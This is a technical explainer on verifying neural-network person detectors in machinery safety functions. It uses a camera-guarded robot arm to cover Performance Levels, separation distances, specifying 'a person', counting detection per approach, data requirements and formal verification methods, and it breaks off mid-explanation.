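# Verification and automated safety configuration of machine-learning components in safety-critical machinery

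## How machines are made safe, and where learned components enter

Machinery safety is the branch of engineering concerned with preventing presses, saws, robots and other powered equipment from injuring the people who work with them. Much of it relies on mechanical measures such as fences, covers and weaker motors. Functional safety is the part that depends on a control system working properly, for example one that stops a press when a hand breaks a light beam. A control system can fail without anybody noticing for weeks, so engineers have to show, before the machine goes into use, that dangerous failures will be rare enough. They have established methods for doing this when the control system consists of switches, relays and hand-written programs. These methods fit much less well when it contains a learned component, which is software, usually a neural network, that got its behaviour from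 training on data.

Suppose an unfenced robot arm loads castings into a machine tool on a factory floor. A camera hangs above it, and a neural network locates people in each image. The arm slows down when someone enters an outer zone and stops when someone enters an inner zone. It stays still until the person has left and pressed a reset button outside. The example uses realistic numbers, and the neural network is its only unusual part.

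### From a hazard to a safety function

The designer of the arm starts with a risk assessment that assumes the machine has no protection. The handbook on machine controls from IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes the steps (IFA, 2017). The designer defines the limits of the machine (its purpose, its users and their foreseeable misuse), lists the hazards in every phase of its life, including cleaning and fault-finding, and estimates how severe and how likely the injury from each hazard would be. Where the risk is too high, the designer first tries to remove the hazard by changing the design, then adds guards and protective devices, and uses warnings and training only for the remaining risk. European law requires manufacturers to follow this order, currently under the Machinery Directive and in future under the Machinery Regulation that replaces it.

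The arm could crush someone against the machine tool. A slower, lighter arm would be less dangerous, but it could not lift castings at the pace the factory needs. A fence would be a cheap solution, but workers fetch finished parts from that spot and the factory wants the floor open. The remaining option is a protective device. What the device does is called a safety function, which Pilz, a maker of safety controls, defines as a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk.

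Most machine builders use ISO 13849-1 for such functions. Its 2023 edition requires the designer to describe each safety function in detail before building anything, and *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from the insurers' umbrella organisation DGUV, lists what belongs in the description. For the arm, the main entries are the trigger (a person entering the inner zone), the reaction (a standstill, which is the arm's safe state) and the permitted response time (0.5 seconds). The function must also work whenever the arm runs automatically, and the arm may restart only after a reset.

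The trigger "a person" is much harder to check than the trigger for a press with a light curtain. There, the trigger would be "beam interrupted", which an engineer can check by putting a stick in the beam.

The description also needs a grade, the required Performance Level (PL), which runs from a to e. The designer finds it by answering three questions:

- Would the injury be slight and reversible, or serious?
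- Does anyone enter the danger zone more often than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there?
- Could a person realistically get out of the way?

The arm can break bones or kill, so the injury is serious. A worker steps in about twice an hour for a minute at a time, which counts as low exposure. ZVEI's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry association, reproduces a draft table that treats a machine part as unavoidable if it moves faster than a metre per second and reaches the person in under a second. The arm is that fast. These three ratings give PL d. If the worker stepped in every ten minutes, the same arm with the same camera would need PL e, so the required level depends on the workplace as well as the machine.

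### How much distance a stop needs

The arm takes a moment to stop, and in that moment the person keeps walking. The inner zone therefore has to reach well beyond the arm. The rule for how far is in ISO 13855, whose current, third edition ISO (2024) brought out in November of that year. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the general formula:

S = (K × T) + D + Z

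S is the separation distance between the edge of the detection zone and the hazard. K is the approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. T is the total time from intrusion to standstill, made up of the safety devices' response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. An engineer who measures T uses the longest of ten measurements. D (D<sub>DS</sub> in the standard) is how far a person can reach past the edge of the zone before the device detects anything, and Z covers allowances for measurement error and similar factors. The 2010 edition used a simpler form, S = (K × T) + C, which still appears in new papers.

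The standard mentions three-dimensional detection zones without specifying how to position them. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) fills the gap with a worked case very like the arm, a camera or laser scanner above a robot. It uses a stopping time of 0.3 seconds. With the arm's 0.5 seconds, and otherwise the same allowances, the sum is:

S = (1,600 × 0.5) + 850 + (50 + 200) = 1,900 mm

Walking accounts for 800 mm. The 850 mm allows for an outstretched arm, because a device that reliably detects only objects about 200 mm thick will detect a torso but may miss a hand. The 50 mm covers error in locating the person, and the last 200 mm allows for a body that has to be entirely inside the zone before the device detects it. The designer adds the total of 1.9 m to the robot's maximum reach, so a robot with a reach of 1.3 m needs a zone 3.2 m in radius.

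A device that could reliably detect an object 55 mm thick would detect an upper arm, which would reduce D to 388 mm and the total to about 1.3 m. At 70 mm, the total would still be nearly 1.8 m. Every extra tenth of a second in T adds 160 mm. If a designer has the system wait for a person to appear in several successive images to avoid false alarms, T increases and the machine needs more floor space.

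The formula relies on assumptions about how people move, and researchers have tested some of them. IFA had twenty people work beside a virtual robot in mixed reality, and the results supported the walking speed of 1,600 mm/s. In its crawling test, however, 41 of 43 school pupils got under an invisible zone whose lower edge was 300 mm above the floor. Only one did when the edge was at 200 mm. A separation distance protects only against the approaches the designer considered, so someone looking for a dropped screw on the floor could pass under a camera zone that begins at knee height.

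For the arm, there is also an assumption about the network. The 200 mm comes from a test with a simple object of that thickness, which makes sense for a sensor that responds to anything large enough. A network trained to find people does not respond to size alone. It may miss the test cylinder but respond strongly to a small, distant, clearly human figure, and it may miss a large man under a tarpaulin. The 1.9 m therefore holds only if someone can show by other means that the network detects every person by the time they are 200 mm inside the zone.

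### Grading the chain

Engineers treat a safety function as a chain with three parts: detection, evaluation and reaction. For the arm, the camera and the network handle detection. A safety controller, a small computer built for the purpose, handles evaluation by comparing the reported positions with the zones and issuing the stop. The brakes and the contactors (heavy electrical switches) that cut the power handle reaction. With the power off and the brakes on, the arm stays where it is. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that a walking robot, by contrast, falls over when it loses power, possibly onto the person it was meant to protect.

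The Performance Level is a rating of the whole chain. Each level covers a range of dangerous failure rates (PFHd), the average probability per hour that the safety function fails and leaves people unprotected. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition shortens the name to PFH and calls it an average frequency, with no technical change. IEC 62061, the other main standard for machine controls, and its parent IEC 61508 use safety integrity levels (SIL) for the same purpose.

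| Performance Level | PFHd (per hour) | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1, or none |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

IFA places PL b in the range of SIL 1, while ZVEI gives it no SIL counterpart. This disagreement doesn't affect the arm, whose safety function is at PL d. That function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous running. A thousand such arms could together have almost nine dangerous failures a year and still meet PL d. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires a person to walk in before anyone has noticed the fault.

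Low failure rates come partly from good components and partly from how the designer arranges them. With redundancy, either of two channels can stop the machine, so one fault does not remove the protection. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect. In a common-cause failure, a single event, such as overheating or a short circuit, disables both channels.

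The failure rates of the parts add up. Ding and colleagues quote a Siemens emergency stop in which the button and its wiring contribute 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the controller 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, and two contactors 1.45 × 10⁻⁹, for a total of roughly 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, comfortably within PL e. If the arm's camera and network replace the button, and the controller and contactors are of the same quality, those two parts use less than one percent of what PL d allows, leaving nearly all of it for detection. But no component catalogue lists a failure rate for the network, and DGUV reports that the software part of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

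### What a neural network computes

A camera delivers an image as a grid of numbers, 921,600 of them for 640 by 480 pixels with three colour values each. The network is a very long formula that turns these numbers into a few scores between 0 and 1, each for the presence of a person at one candidate spot in the picture. The formula consists of layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a separate number, called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The first layer takes in the pixel values, and each later layer takes in the results of the one before.

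The weights are set by training. Annotators first mark the people in many thousands of images. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first scores are meaningless. A formula called the loss function measures how far the scores are from the marks. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the loss, adjusts the weight slightly in that direction, and then moves on to the next batch of images. There can be millions or billions of weights, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies. Nobody writes down what a person looks like during this process, and nobody can read such a description from the weights afterwards.

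A designer still has to choose the threshold score at which the arm reacts. With a low threshold, the network misses fewer people, but the arm also stops for objects such as a coat on a hook. Workers who lose time to needless stops start looking for ways to bypass the safeguard. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to keep the incentive to do so small.

Some errors remain however long a network is trained. The National Academies committee points out that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that zero loss on the training images would guarantee nothing about performance on new ones. Mathematical bounds on the error with new images rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. The network is least trustworthy on inputs unlike its training data, and with images it is hard to identify such inputs. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*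 (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, states that an algorithm inherits the imperfections of its data. If few training images show people kneeling, the arm's network may do badly with people who kneel.

The committee compares an error rate of 5 percent, which is excellent on the image-recognition test ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers expect of critical subsystems. It concludes that statistical learning alone cannot realistically close the gap. The comparison is too rough to give a precise factor. The ImageNet figure counts mistakes per image, while the standards count failures per hour. ImageNet also tests the naming of objects in photographs, the arm needs 10⁻⁶ rather than 10⁻⁹, and a person the network misses in one image may be detected in the next, a fraction of a second later. But the arm's camera produces tens of thousands of images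 an hour, so an error rate that is excellent on an image test can still be far too high if the errors occur in consecutive images.

### Why a missed person is not like a broken switch

Safety engineers distinguish two kinds of safety function failure. In a random hardware failure, a part breaks or wears out at an unpredictable time, as when the contacts of a switch weld together. Manufacturers can estimate how often this happens from tests and field experience, and those estimates are used to calculate the PFHd. A systematic failure comes from the design or specification and recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer forgot to connect the camera signal in a rarely used operating mode, the arm will ignore people every time it runs in that mode. Software does not wear out, so ZVEI classes all software failures as systematic.

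A network's failure to detect a person resembles the forgotten signal much more than the welded contacts. With its weights fixed, the network always gives the same scores for the same image. If it misses a worker in a grey overall bending over a grey pallet in poor light, it will miss the next worker in those conditions too. Replacing the camera with another of the same type doesn't help, and neither does adding a second camera beside it that feeds a copy of the same network, because both copies fail together. Only a design change helps, such as different training data, a different sensor or better lighting. This closely matches the definition of a systematic failure in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety whose text is in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

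The resemblance to a systematic fault in ordinary software is imperfect. Such a fault departs from the software's specification, and a reviewer can in principle find the line that causes it. The network has no faulty line, and may be doing exactly what its training made it do on an image that was harder than the training images. For road vehicles, a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from systems that work as intended but meet a situation beyond their abilities. The misses also look random from outside, because who bends over which pallet in what light is partly a matter of chance. It therefore makes sense to ask how often they occur, even though each has a fixed cause.

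Machinery standards mainly quantify random hardware failures. For systematic failures, they rely on a written safety plan, reviews at every stage, tests against the specification, and stricter measures for software at higher Performance Levels. This division was reasonable when a careful team could hope to remove nearly all the design faults from a short program. It suits learned functions poorly because, as TR 5469 explains, their developers start less from a specification and more from observed data, so the established measures need additions. Without those additions, the arm could have a camera whose electronics achieve a very low PFHd but whose network regularly fails to detect kneeling people, and the Performance Level calculated from the hardware would not reflect the network's failures.

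### Three places for AI around a machine

Where the learned component sits matters a great deal. TR 5469 covers three uses of AI and further grades them by how directly the AI affects safety and how well existing standards fit the technique.

The arm as described has **AI inside the safety function**. If the network fails to detect someone and nothing else intervenes, the arm does not stop. All the difficulties above apply in full, and the designer has to produce evidence about the network itself.

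**AI-controlled equipment with a conventional safety function around it.** Suppose a network plans the arm's movements, and an ordinary laser scanner and safety controller stop the arm when anything enters the zone. The stop does not depend on the network, so engineers can assess the scanner and controller by the usual methods. However, this independence is easily lost. The 1.9 m distance assumes a stopping time of 0.5 seconds, and a fast arm with a heavy casting takes longer to stop than a slow, empty one. If the network can choose speeds and loads beyond those at which the stopping time was measured, the arm may stop too late even when the scanner works correctly. Limits on speed and load therefore have to sit outside the network as well. The arrangement also reduces output, since a simple scanner stops the arm for a passing trolley as well as for a person.

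When AI is used as a design tool, it has no part in running the machine. It helps to write the safety program or proposes the safety configuration: which devices to use, how large the zones should be, how fast the arm may move, and what Performance Level each function needs. Its mistakes become systematic failures in a system that may contain no AI. For example, if a tool copied the 0.3-second stopping time from DGUV's worked example for an arm that needs 0.5 seconds, it would set the safety distance at 1.58 m instead of 1.90 m. The arm could then still be moving when someone reached it, even if every component worked as specified. An engineer can check the stopping time at a desk or with a stopwatch before anyone goes near the arm, whereas nobody has time to check the output of a network that has to stop the arm within half a second.

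## Stating what a learned component must do

A specification is a statement of what a component must do, precise enough for an engineer to decide whether a given behaviour complies. A light curtain's specification can be a single sentence: when an object at least 30 mm thick enters the field, the curtain must switch its output off within 20 milliseconds. The developers of the arm's network have a training objective, a test set and an operating domain, each of which people easily mistake for a specification.

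The loss function, which training minimizes, averages the errors over the training images without distinguishing tolerable errors from intolerable ones. The National Academies committee points out that statistical learning keeps overall error low by doing worse on rare cases to do better on common ones. If one training image in a thousand shows a crouching worker, a network can fail on every such image with almost no effect on its average error.

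A test set is a collection of images labelled with the right answers. A network that passes may still fail on anything the test set leaves out. The operating domain is the stated range of conditions, such as lighting and camera height, in which the network has to work. It specifies where a requirement applies, but not what the network must do there.

### From the hazard to the network

Safety requirements usually concern the whole machine, while developers measure the accuracy of a network. In automated driving, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that safety cases for learned components lacked the argument connecting the two. For the arm, the connection runs like this:

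1. The hazard is that the moving arm crushes someone against the machine tool.
2. The safety function brings the arm to a standstill within 0.5 seconds of a person entering the inner zone.
3. Suppose the brakes need 0.25 seconds with the heaviest casting, and the controller and contactors another 0.05. The camera and network then have 0.2 seconds.
4. The camera takes an image every 0.05 seconds, and the network needs 0.05 seconds to process it. If a person crosses the line just after one image, the results of the next three arrive after 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 seconds. The network must detect the person in at least one of them.

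Waiting for a fourth image would add 80 mm to the separation distance. The other parts of the requirement come from the risk assessment, the site and the separation distance.

| Question | Requirement on the network | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Which people? | Anyone on the floor, in any clothing, standing, walking, crouching or crawling, alone or in a group | Risk assessment |
| Where? | From 200 mm inside the edge of the 3.2 m zone | Separation distance |
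| In what light? | 200 to 20,000 lux | Measurements on site |
| How soon? | In at least one of the first three images | Response time |
| How exactly located? | Within 50 mm, about three pixels if the picture's 480 rows span 8 m | Allowance in the separation distance |
| How often may it fail? | At most one approach in two million | PL d, two approaches an hour |

The last row is the least settled. PL d's limit is one dangerous failure per million hours, which at two approaches an hour means one missed approach in two million. Applying a rate meant for hardware to a network's misses stretches the standard, but a miss seems at least as serious as a hardware failure, since a person is always present when an approach is missed, while a contactor usually fails with nobody near the arm.

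Published requirements can be much looser. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out a full chain of requirements for a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. Its network must recognise a pedestrian whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away. It may miss pedestrians within 50 m in up to 7 percent of images, must reach 93 percent accuracy within 80 m, and must locate each pedestrian to within 50 cm. The 93 percent figure comes from an illustration in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a method for arguing that a learned component is safe. SMIRK's developers adopted the figure, then checked in simulation that it was workable. The car has a driver who can also brake, which excuses some of this looseness, but nobody stands ready to stop the arm.

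### Drawing the operating domain

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* and found that many had difficulty writing requirements in advance and relied on scenarios and operating domains instead. SMIRK's domain is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road on a clear day with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A small domain makes the requirements easier to meet, but it doesn't change the conditions on site. On the factory floor, for example, the limit of one person would be exceeded whenever two workers carried something together.

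The arm's task is easier than a car's because its camera, floor and lamps don't move. The most useful limits are ones a simple instrument can check. For example, a light meter can stop the arm when the light falls below 200 lux. Checking that there is no steam in front of the camera would probably require another image classifier, and the National Academies committee warns that a domain detector built by machine learning makes its own errors.

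Designers can exclude darkness by stopping the arm when it gets dark, but they cannot exclude crouching, because a worker who drops a screw will crouch to pick it up. SMIRK covers only upright pedestrians, so its data requirements call for images of upright pedestrians from every angle. If the arm's requirement also left out crouching people, they would be missing from the training images and then from the test images, and the component could achieve perfect test results without ever being tested on a crouching person. An example requirement by Hawkins and colleagues avoids this by including detection of a person in any pose.

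### Counting approaches instead of images

Developers often report a detector's quality as accuracy per image, which is a poor measure of whether the arm will stop in time. A worker who stays in the inner zone for a minute appears in 1,200 images, but only the first three affect whether the arm stops in time. A network that misses the worker in those three images and detects the worker in all the others is right in 99.75 percent of images, yet it stops the arm too late every time.

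Errors also cluster, so two networks that each miss people in 1 percent of images can fail to detect an approaching worker at very different rates. One misses at random, so it misses three images in a row about once in a million approaches. The other always detects 99 out of 100 workers but never detects the hundredth, whose overalls are the colour of the floor, so it misses three images in a row on one approach in a hundred.

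Real detectors have at least some of this clustering. According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), the chance of detection is correlated over time because it depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In the paper's example from real traffic, a detector that has been following a vehicle loses it for three time steps, and the arm's whole allowance is three images. In simulated driving behind another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75 percent. The length of the gaps without detection had a much larger effect.

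Per-image scores can still help a developer choose between networks, although they don't give the failure rate of either. *GateTrace* (2026) compared such scores with the number of people that tracking programs detected crossing a line in a crowd. One program scored higher on three image-based measures, while another detected five more crossings by barely visible people. Such reversals occurred in only three of 56 comparisons, so the program that did better on one measure was usually not clearly worse on the other.

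Can a designer calculate the per-image accuracy that a safety target requires? Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, did so for a network that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The network gets 12 images of a sign and has to detect it in at least six, so it fails with seven or more misses. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, then:

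P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12. The safety objective allows a missed sign in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, and the calculated probability stays within that limit for p up to 0.124. Pai limits p to 0.1, which gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Successive images of one sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. The paper assumes independence only to set the requirement and rules out that assumption for checking the finished network. This works only if the objective for the whole taxi operation still applies alongside the limit for single images. A network that fails to detect one sign in ten in any image, and detects the rest in every image, meets the single-image limit of 0.1 but misses the objective by a factor of 500.

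For the arm, the spread is even wider. If misses were independent, a miss rate of 0.79 percent per image would keep the probability of three misses in a row below one in two million. If all three images succeed or fail together, the miss rate itself has to be below one in two million, which is about 16,000 times stricter. A designer can't derive the required miss rate per image without knowing how strongly the misses cluster.

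The requirement therefore has to count approaches. An approach begins when a person is 200 mm inside the zone while the arm is running, and counts as a success if the network detects the person in one of the next three images. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) uses a similar criterion for road traffic, where the network must detect each pedestrian in the critical range within any sequence of N images. N depends on the machine. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the example car loses track of a stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses and crashes after five more.

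SMIRK also requires that, in 99 percent of five-image sequences, the network miss a pedestrian no more than once. If misses were independent, a network with the 7 percent miss rate SMIRK permits would miss more than once in about 4 percent of sequences, and the rule allows only 1 percent. The sequence rule is therefore stricter than the miss-rate limit, even if misses don't cluster.

It is useful to record how far each person got before the first detection, as well as whether the approach succeeded. A thousand successes with detection in the first image are much more reassuring than a thousand with detection in the third. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes a real pedestrian whom the detector first found 2.5 seconds before the projected collision, which an average over images would not show. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) scores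 pedestrian tracking by events along each person's path, including the delay before tracking becomes stable.

Whether misses after the first detection matter depends on the rest of the machine. The arm stays stopped until someone presses reset, so later misses can do harm only if a second person is still inside when that happens. By contrast, the robot in *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (2025) returns to normal speed when its network has not detected anyone for a set period. A long enough run of misses at any point in the visit is then dangerous, so the measure would have to cover the whole visit.

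The limit on false alarms also needs to be a rate per hour, for the same reason. SMIRK allows false alarms in 0.1 percent of images, which is tolerable because the radar has to report an object on a collision course first. The arm's camera takes 72,000 images an hour, so the same limit would permit 72 false alarms in that time.

### Can anyone specify "a person"?

The table above contains the word "person" without defining it. Many researchers regard this as the central obstacle to verifying learned perception. Their argument has four premises:

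1. To verify a component, engineers need a specification to compare it with.
2. Nobody can define "person" in terms of pixel values.
3. Developers therefore use labelled examples in place of a definition.
4. A finite set of examples leaves open what the network does with every other image.

If all four hold, nobody can verify that the network detects people.

**The need for a specification.** *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) observes that without requirements any behaviour is acceptable. The kind of specification needed depends on its use: a proof needs a formula that a computer can evaluate on an image, while a test needs only someone who knows the right answer in each case. The table states its requirements in terms of people and floor distances in millimetres, so a test engineer can check them with volunteers, a tape measure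 and a switched-off arm.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to define "pedestrian". An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But someone in a wheelchair with one arm and a hidden head is also a pedestrian, and doesn't fit that description. The description also relies on "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". Nobody has solved these problems, so the definition is still missing. How much this matters depends on the case.

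A crouching worker is plainly a person, and the only danger is that the requirement omits crouching. When a stack of pallets half hides a worker, the image may not contain enough information to detect them. In *GateTrace*, two people reviewed 40 crossings that every earlier tracking program had missed. Both could confirm 18, and in each of those they saw some part of the body before and after the crossing. So it is reasonable to require detection when, for example, the head and one shoulder are visible. If the pallets hide the worker completely, no network can detect the worker, and the designer has to add a camera or keep pallets out of the area.

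A mannequin is a borderline case of the concept. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using context, since a figure in a shop window is probably not a pedestrian. The arm doesn't need to make this distinction. Stopping for a mannequin loses some production, but ignoring a motionless worker can be fatal, so the designer can specify a stop for both. A protective function can treat every doubtful case as a person, provided such cases are rare enough that workers don't start bypassing it.

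In current practice, developers usually specify what a learned component must do through examples instead of a definition. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the choice of training data and loss function replaces a formal specification, so engineers have no individual statements to trace a behaviour to. The annotators' habits then become part of the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30 percent fewer errors once three eye specialists had settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote. Similarly, if annotators skip half-hidden factory workers, the network learns to skip them too. But developers can still write requirements alongside the examples and check the labels against them.

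A model that is correct on every example image can still be wrong on other images. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, note that this is a logical limit of generalising from examples. Tests of ordinary software have the same limit, but a reviewer can also read the program. Kaindl and Kramer propose an "applicability domain", an idea from chemical risk assessment, inside which a model may interpolate between its examples and must keep its error rates below set thresholds. They leave the method for drawing the domain's boundary to future work. Drawing it is the hard part for images, because it is unclear whether an image of a worker under a tarpaulin lies between the training images or outside them.

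The argument rules out a proof that the network detects every person in every possible image, but engineers may still be able to state what the network must do and test whether it does so on the factory floor.

### What engineers can specify exactly

Some learned components work with numbers of known meaning and don't have to recognise anything. Certain aircraft collision-avoidance systems look up their advice in a large table, and engineers have trained small networks to reproduce such a table in less memory. The table gives the right answer for each combination of distance, angle and speed it lists. A network that plans the arm's movements also works with numbers of known meaning, so a designer can write "if anyone is in the outer zone, the commanded speed is at most 250 mm/s". Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, consider formal verification promising for such well-specified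 systems and unsuitable for the perception systems of vehicles, whose specifications have no clear bounds.

When a requirement cannot be completely specified, a stricter one may be specifiable. Salay and Czarnecki note that "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" does. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the second requirement covers the first. They would have developers look for such a substitute before using machine learning, and program the function conventionally if one exists. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that uses a stricter requirement but still relies on machine learning to meet it. The robot stops when a network estimates that anything occupies more than 0.1 percent of the stop zone, so it needs no definition of a person. The network can still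 misjudge occupancy, and the system is an uncertified research prototype. Under the same requirement, the arm would have to stop for every trolley.

Designers can also specify part of a perception network's behaviour:

- **Robustness:** changing each pixel by less than a stated amount doesn't change the decision.
- **Invariance:** a stated change to the image g, such as shifting it one pixel to the right, leaves the output the same. In symbols, F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.
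- **Monotonicity:** moving an input in one direction never moves the output in the wrong direction. For example, a planner never raises the arm's speed because a person has come closer.
- **Bounded output:** the output stays within fixed limits whatever the input.
- **Consistency over time:** a person detected in the middle of the zone doesn't vanish without crossing its edge.

Robustness, invariance and consistency are precise properties, but they don't require the network to detect anyone. A network that never reports a person satisfies all three. Khlaaf and Ryan add that robustness around chosen images is weak evidence, because nobody can list all the images the camera will deliver.

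A more ambitious approach uses human eyesight as the reference. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) showed about 2,000 people pictures altered in eight ways, including blur, brightness and artificial frost. They estimated how much alteration people tolerate, on a scale where 0 means no harmful visible change. The limit for frost was 0.84, and up to that limit a network must be at least as accurate as it is on the unaltered pictures. A computer can check this, and the checks exposed weaknesses that other methods missed. The experiment involved recognising cars, so the arm would need its own experiment. The requirement is also relative, so a network that misses crouching workers in clear pictures may miss them in frosty ones too and still comply.

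### Requirements on the data

If examples serve as part of the specification, engineers can at least set requirements for the examples. Hawkins and colleagues ask for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the arm, relevant images come from a camera at the same height and angle as in operation. Complete data include every pose, entry direction and lighting level in the operating domain. Accurate data have correct labels, which requires a rule for where to mark a person partly hidden by a pallet. Balanced data do not underrepresent any condition, for example by including only a handful of night-shift images among thousands.

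ISO/IEC links these demands to the hazard analysis. Each dangerous scenario must have matching data, and the test data must cover its reasonable variations in sufficient number and diversity. The results must also be stable under changes that a person would consider irrelevant. An auditor can check much of this by counting. SMIRK's developers used a script to generate 616 scenarios for each of eight simulated figures, varying speed, direction and distance. They kept some figures, including the child and the construction worker, out of training so that the final test used figures new to the network. The National Academies committee suggests having several teams write the data requirements independently, because a pose listed by only one team indicates a gap in the other lists.

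Auditing the data cannot show what the network learned from them. ISO/IEC warns that well-designed data do not guarantee the intended behaviour, and that examples added to reduce one risk can affect how the network handles another. A thousand extra images of crouching workers might make the network worse at detecting people behind pallets, so developers have to repeat the tests for every scenario after each addition.

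Deliberately adding rare cases also changes what the test results mean. Salay and Czarnecki want dangerous situations to be better represented than harmless ones, which is sensible for training. But if people crouch in a fifth of the test approaches and in only one in five hundred on the factory floor, the overall failure rate in the test is not the rate to expect in use. The developers have to report each scenario separately, measure how often it occurs at the site, and weight the results accordingly.

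## Proving properties of a trained network

Tests leave nearly all possible inputs untried. Formal verification can sometimes prove that a trained network meets a requirement for every input in a stated set, if an engineer can write the requirement as a formula. The engineer states a set D of inputs and a set P of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that f(x) lies in P for every x in D, where f is the function the network computes.

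For a network that plans the arm's movements, D could contain every situation with a person in the outer zone, and P every commanded speed up to 250 mm/s. The camera network is harder, because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a person. Researchers usually settle for a much smaller set, made up of one sample image x* and everything close to it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write it as:

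D = {x : ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε}

The double bars stand for the distance between two images, commonly the largest change in any single pixel value. With this distance and an ε of one brightness step out of 255, every pixel value may rise or fall by one step. P contains the outputs that give the image the same label as x*. A network with this property is locally robust around x*.

### Proof, testing and adversarial search

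Each image from the arm's camera consists of 921,600 numbers. If each number may go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, D contains 3^921,600 images, a number with more than 439,000 digits. Testing a million of them would cover a negligible fraction of D.

Adversarial search is a more purposeful kind of testing. The search program starts at a random image in D and calculates, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the score of the right label. It changes each value slightly in the direction that reduces the score, then repeats the process. If it reaches an image that the network misclassifies, that counterexample disproves the property. If it finds none, the property may still be false. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes contest problems whose proposers searched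 around each image from 1,000 starting points, with 100 steps each. The proposers concluded only that they had removed most of the images with counterexamples.

A proof covers all the images in D at once. Many verifiers first search for a counterexample, because one is easy to check, and attempt a proof only if they find none.

### How verifiers find a proof

A tiny network is enough to show the methods. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is:

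y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU is the usual name for replacing a unit's negative sum with zero. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5, which holds because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove this using steps that also work on networks too large for anyone to understand by inspection.

The most direct method treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases. The unit is either on, with an input of at least 0 and an output equal to that input, or off, with an input of at most 0 and an output of 0. The verifier encodes these choices, the range of x and the opposite of the property, y > 1.5, as constraints. A general-purpose solver then searches for values that satisfy all of them. Two units give four combinations. If only the first unit is on, y equals x, and if only the second is on, y equals −x, so y is at most 1 in either case. Both units can be on, or both off,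 only at x = 0, where y is 0. No combination allows y > 1.5, so the property is proved.

Some verifiers use SMT solvers, which combine logical choices with arithmetic. Others use mixed-integer programming, which represents each choice by a variable that must be 0 or 1. With both methods, each additional unit can double the number of combinations, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but they still fail on large networks.

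Bound propagation avoids the choices. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value, layer by layer. Here x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that both units depend on the same x.

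Linear bounds do keep it. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

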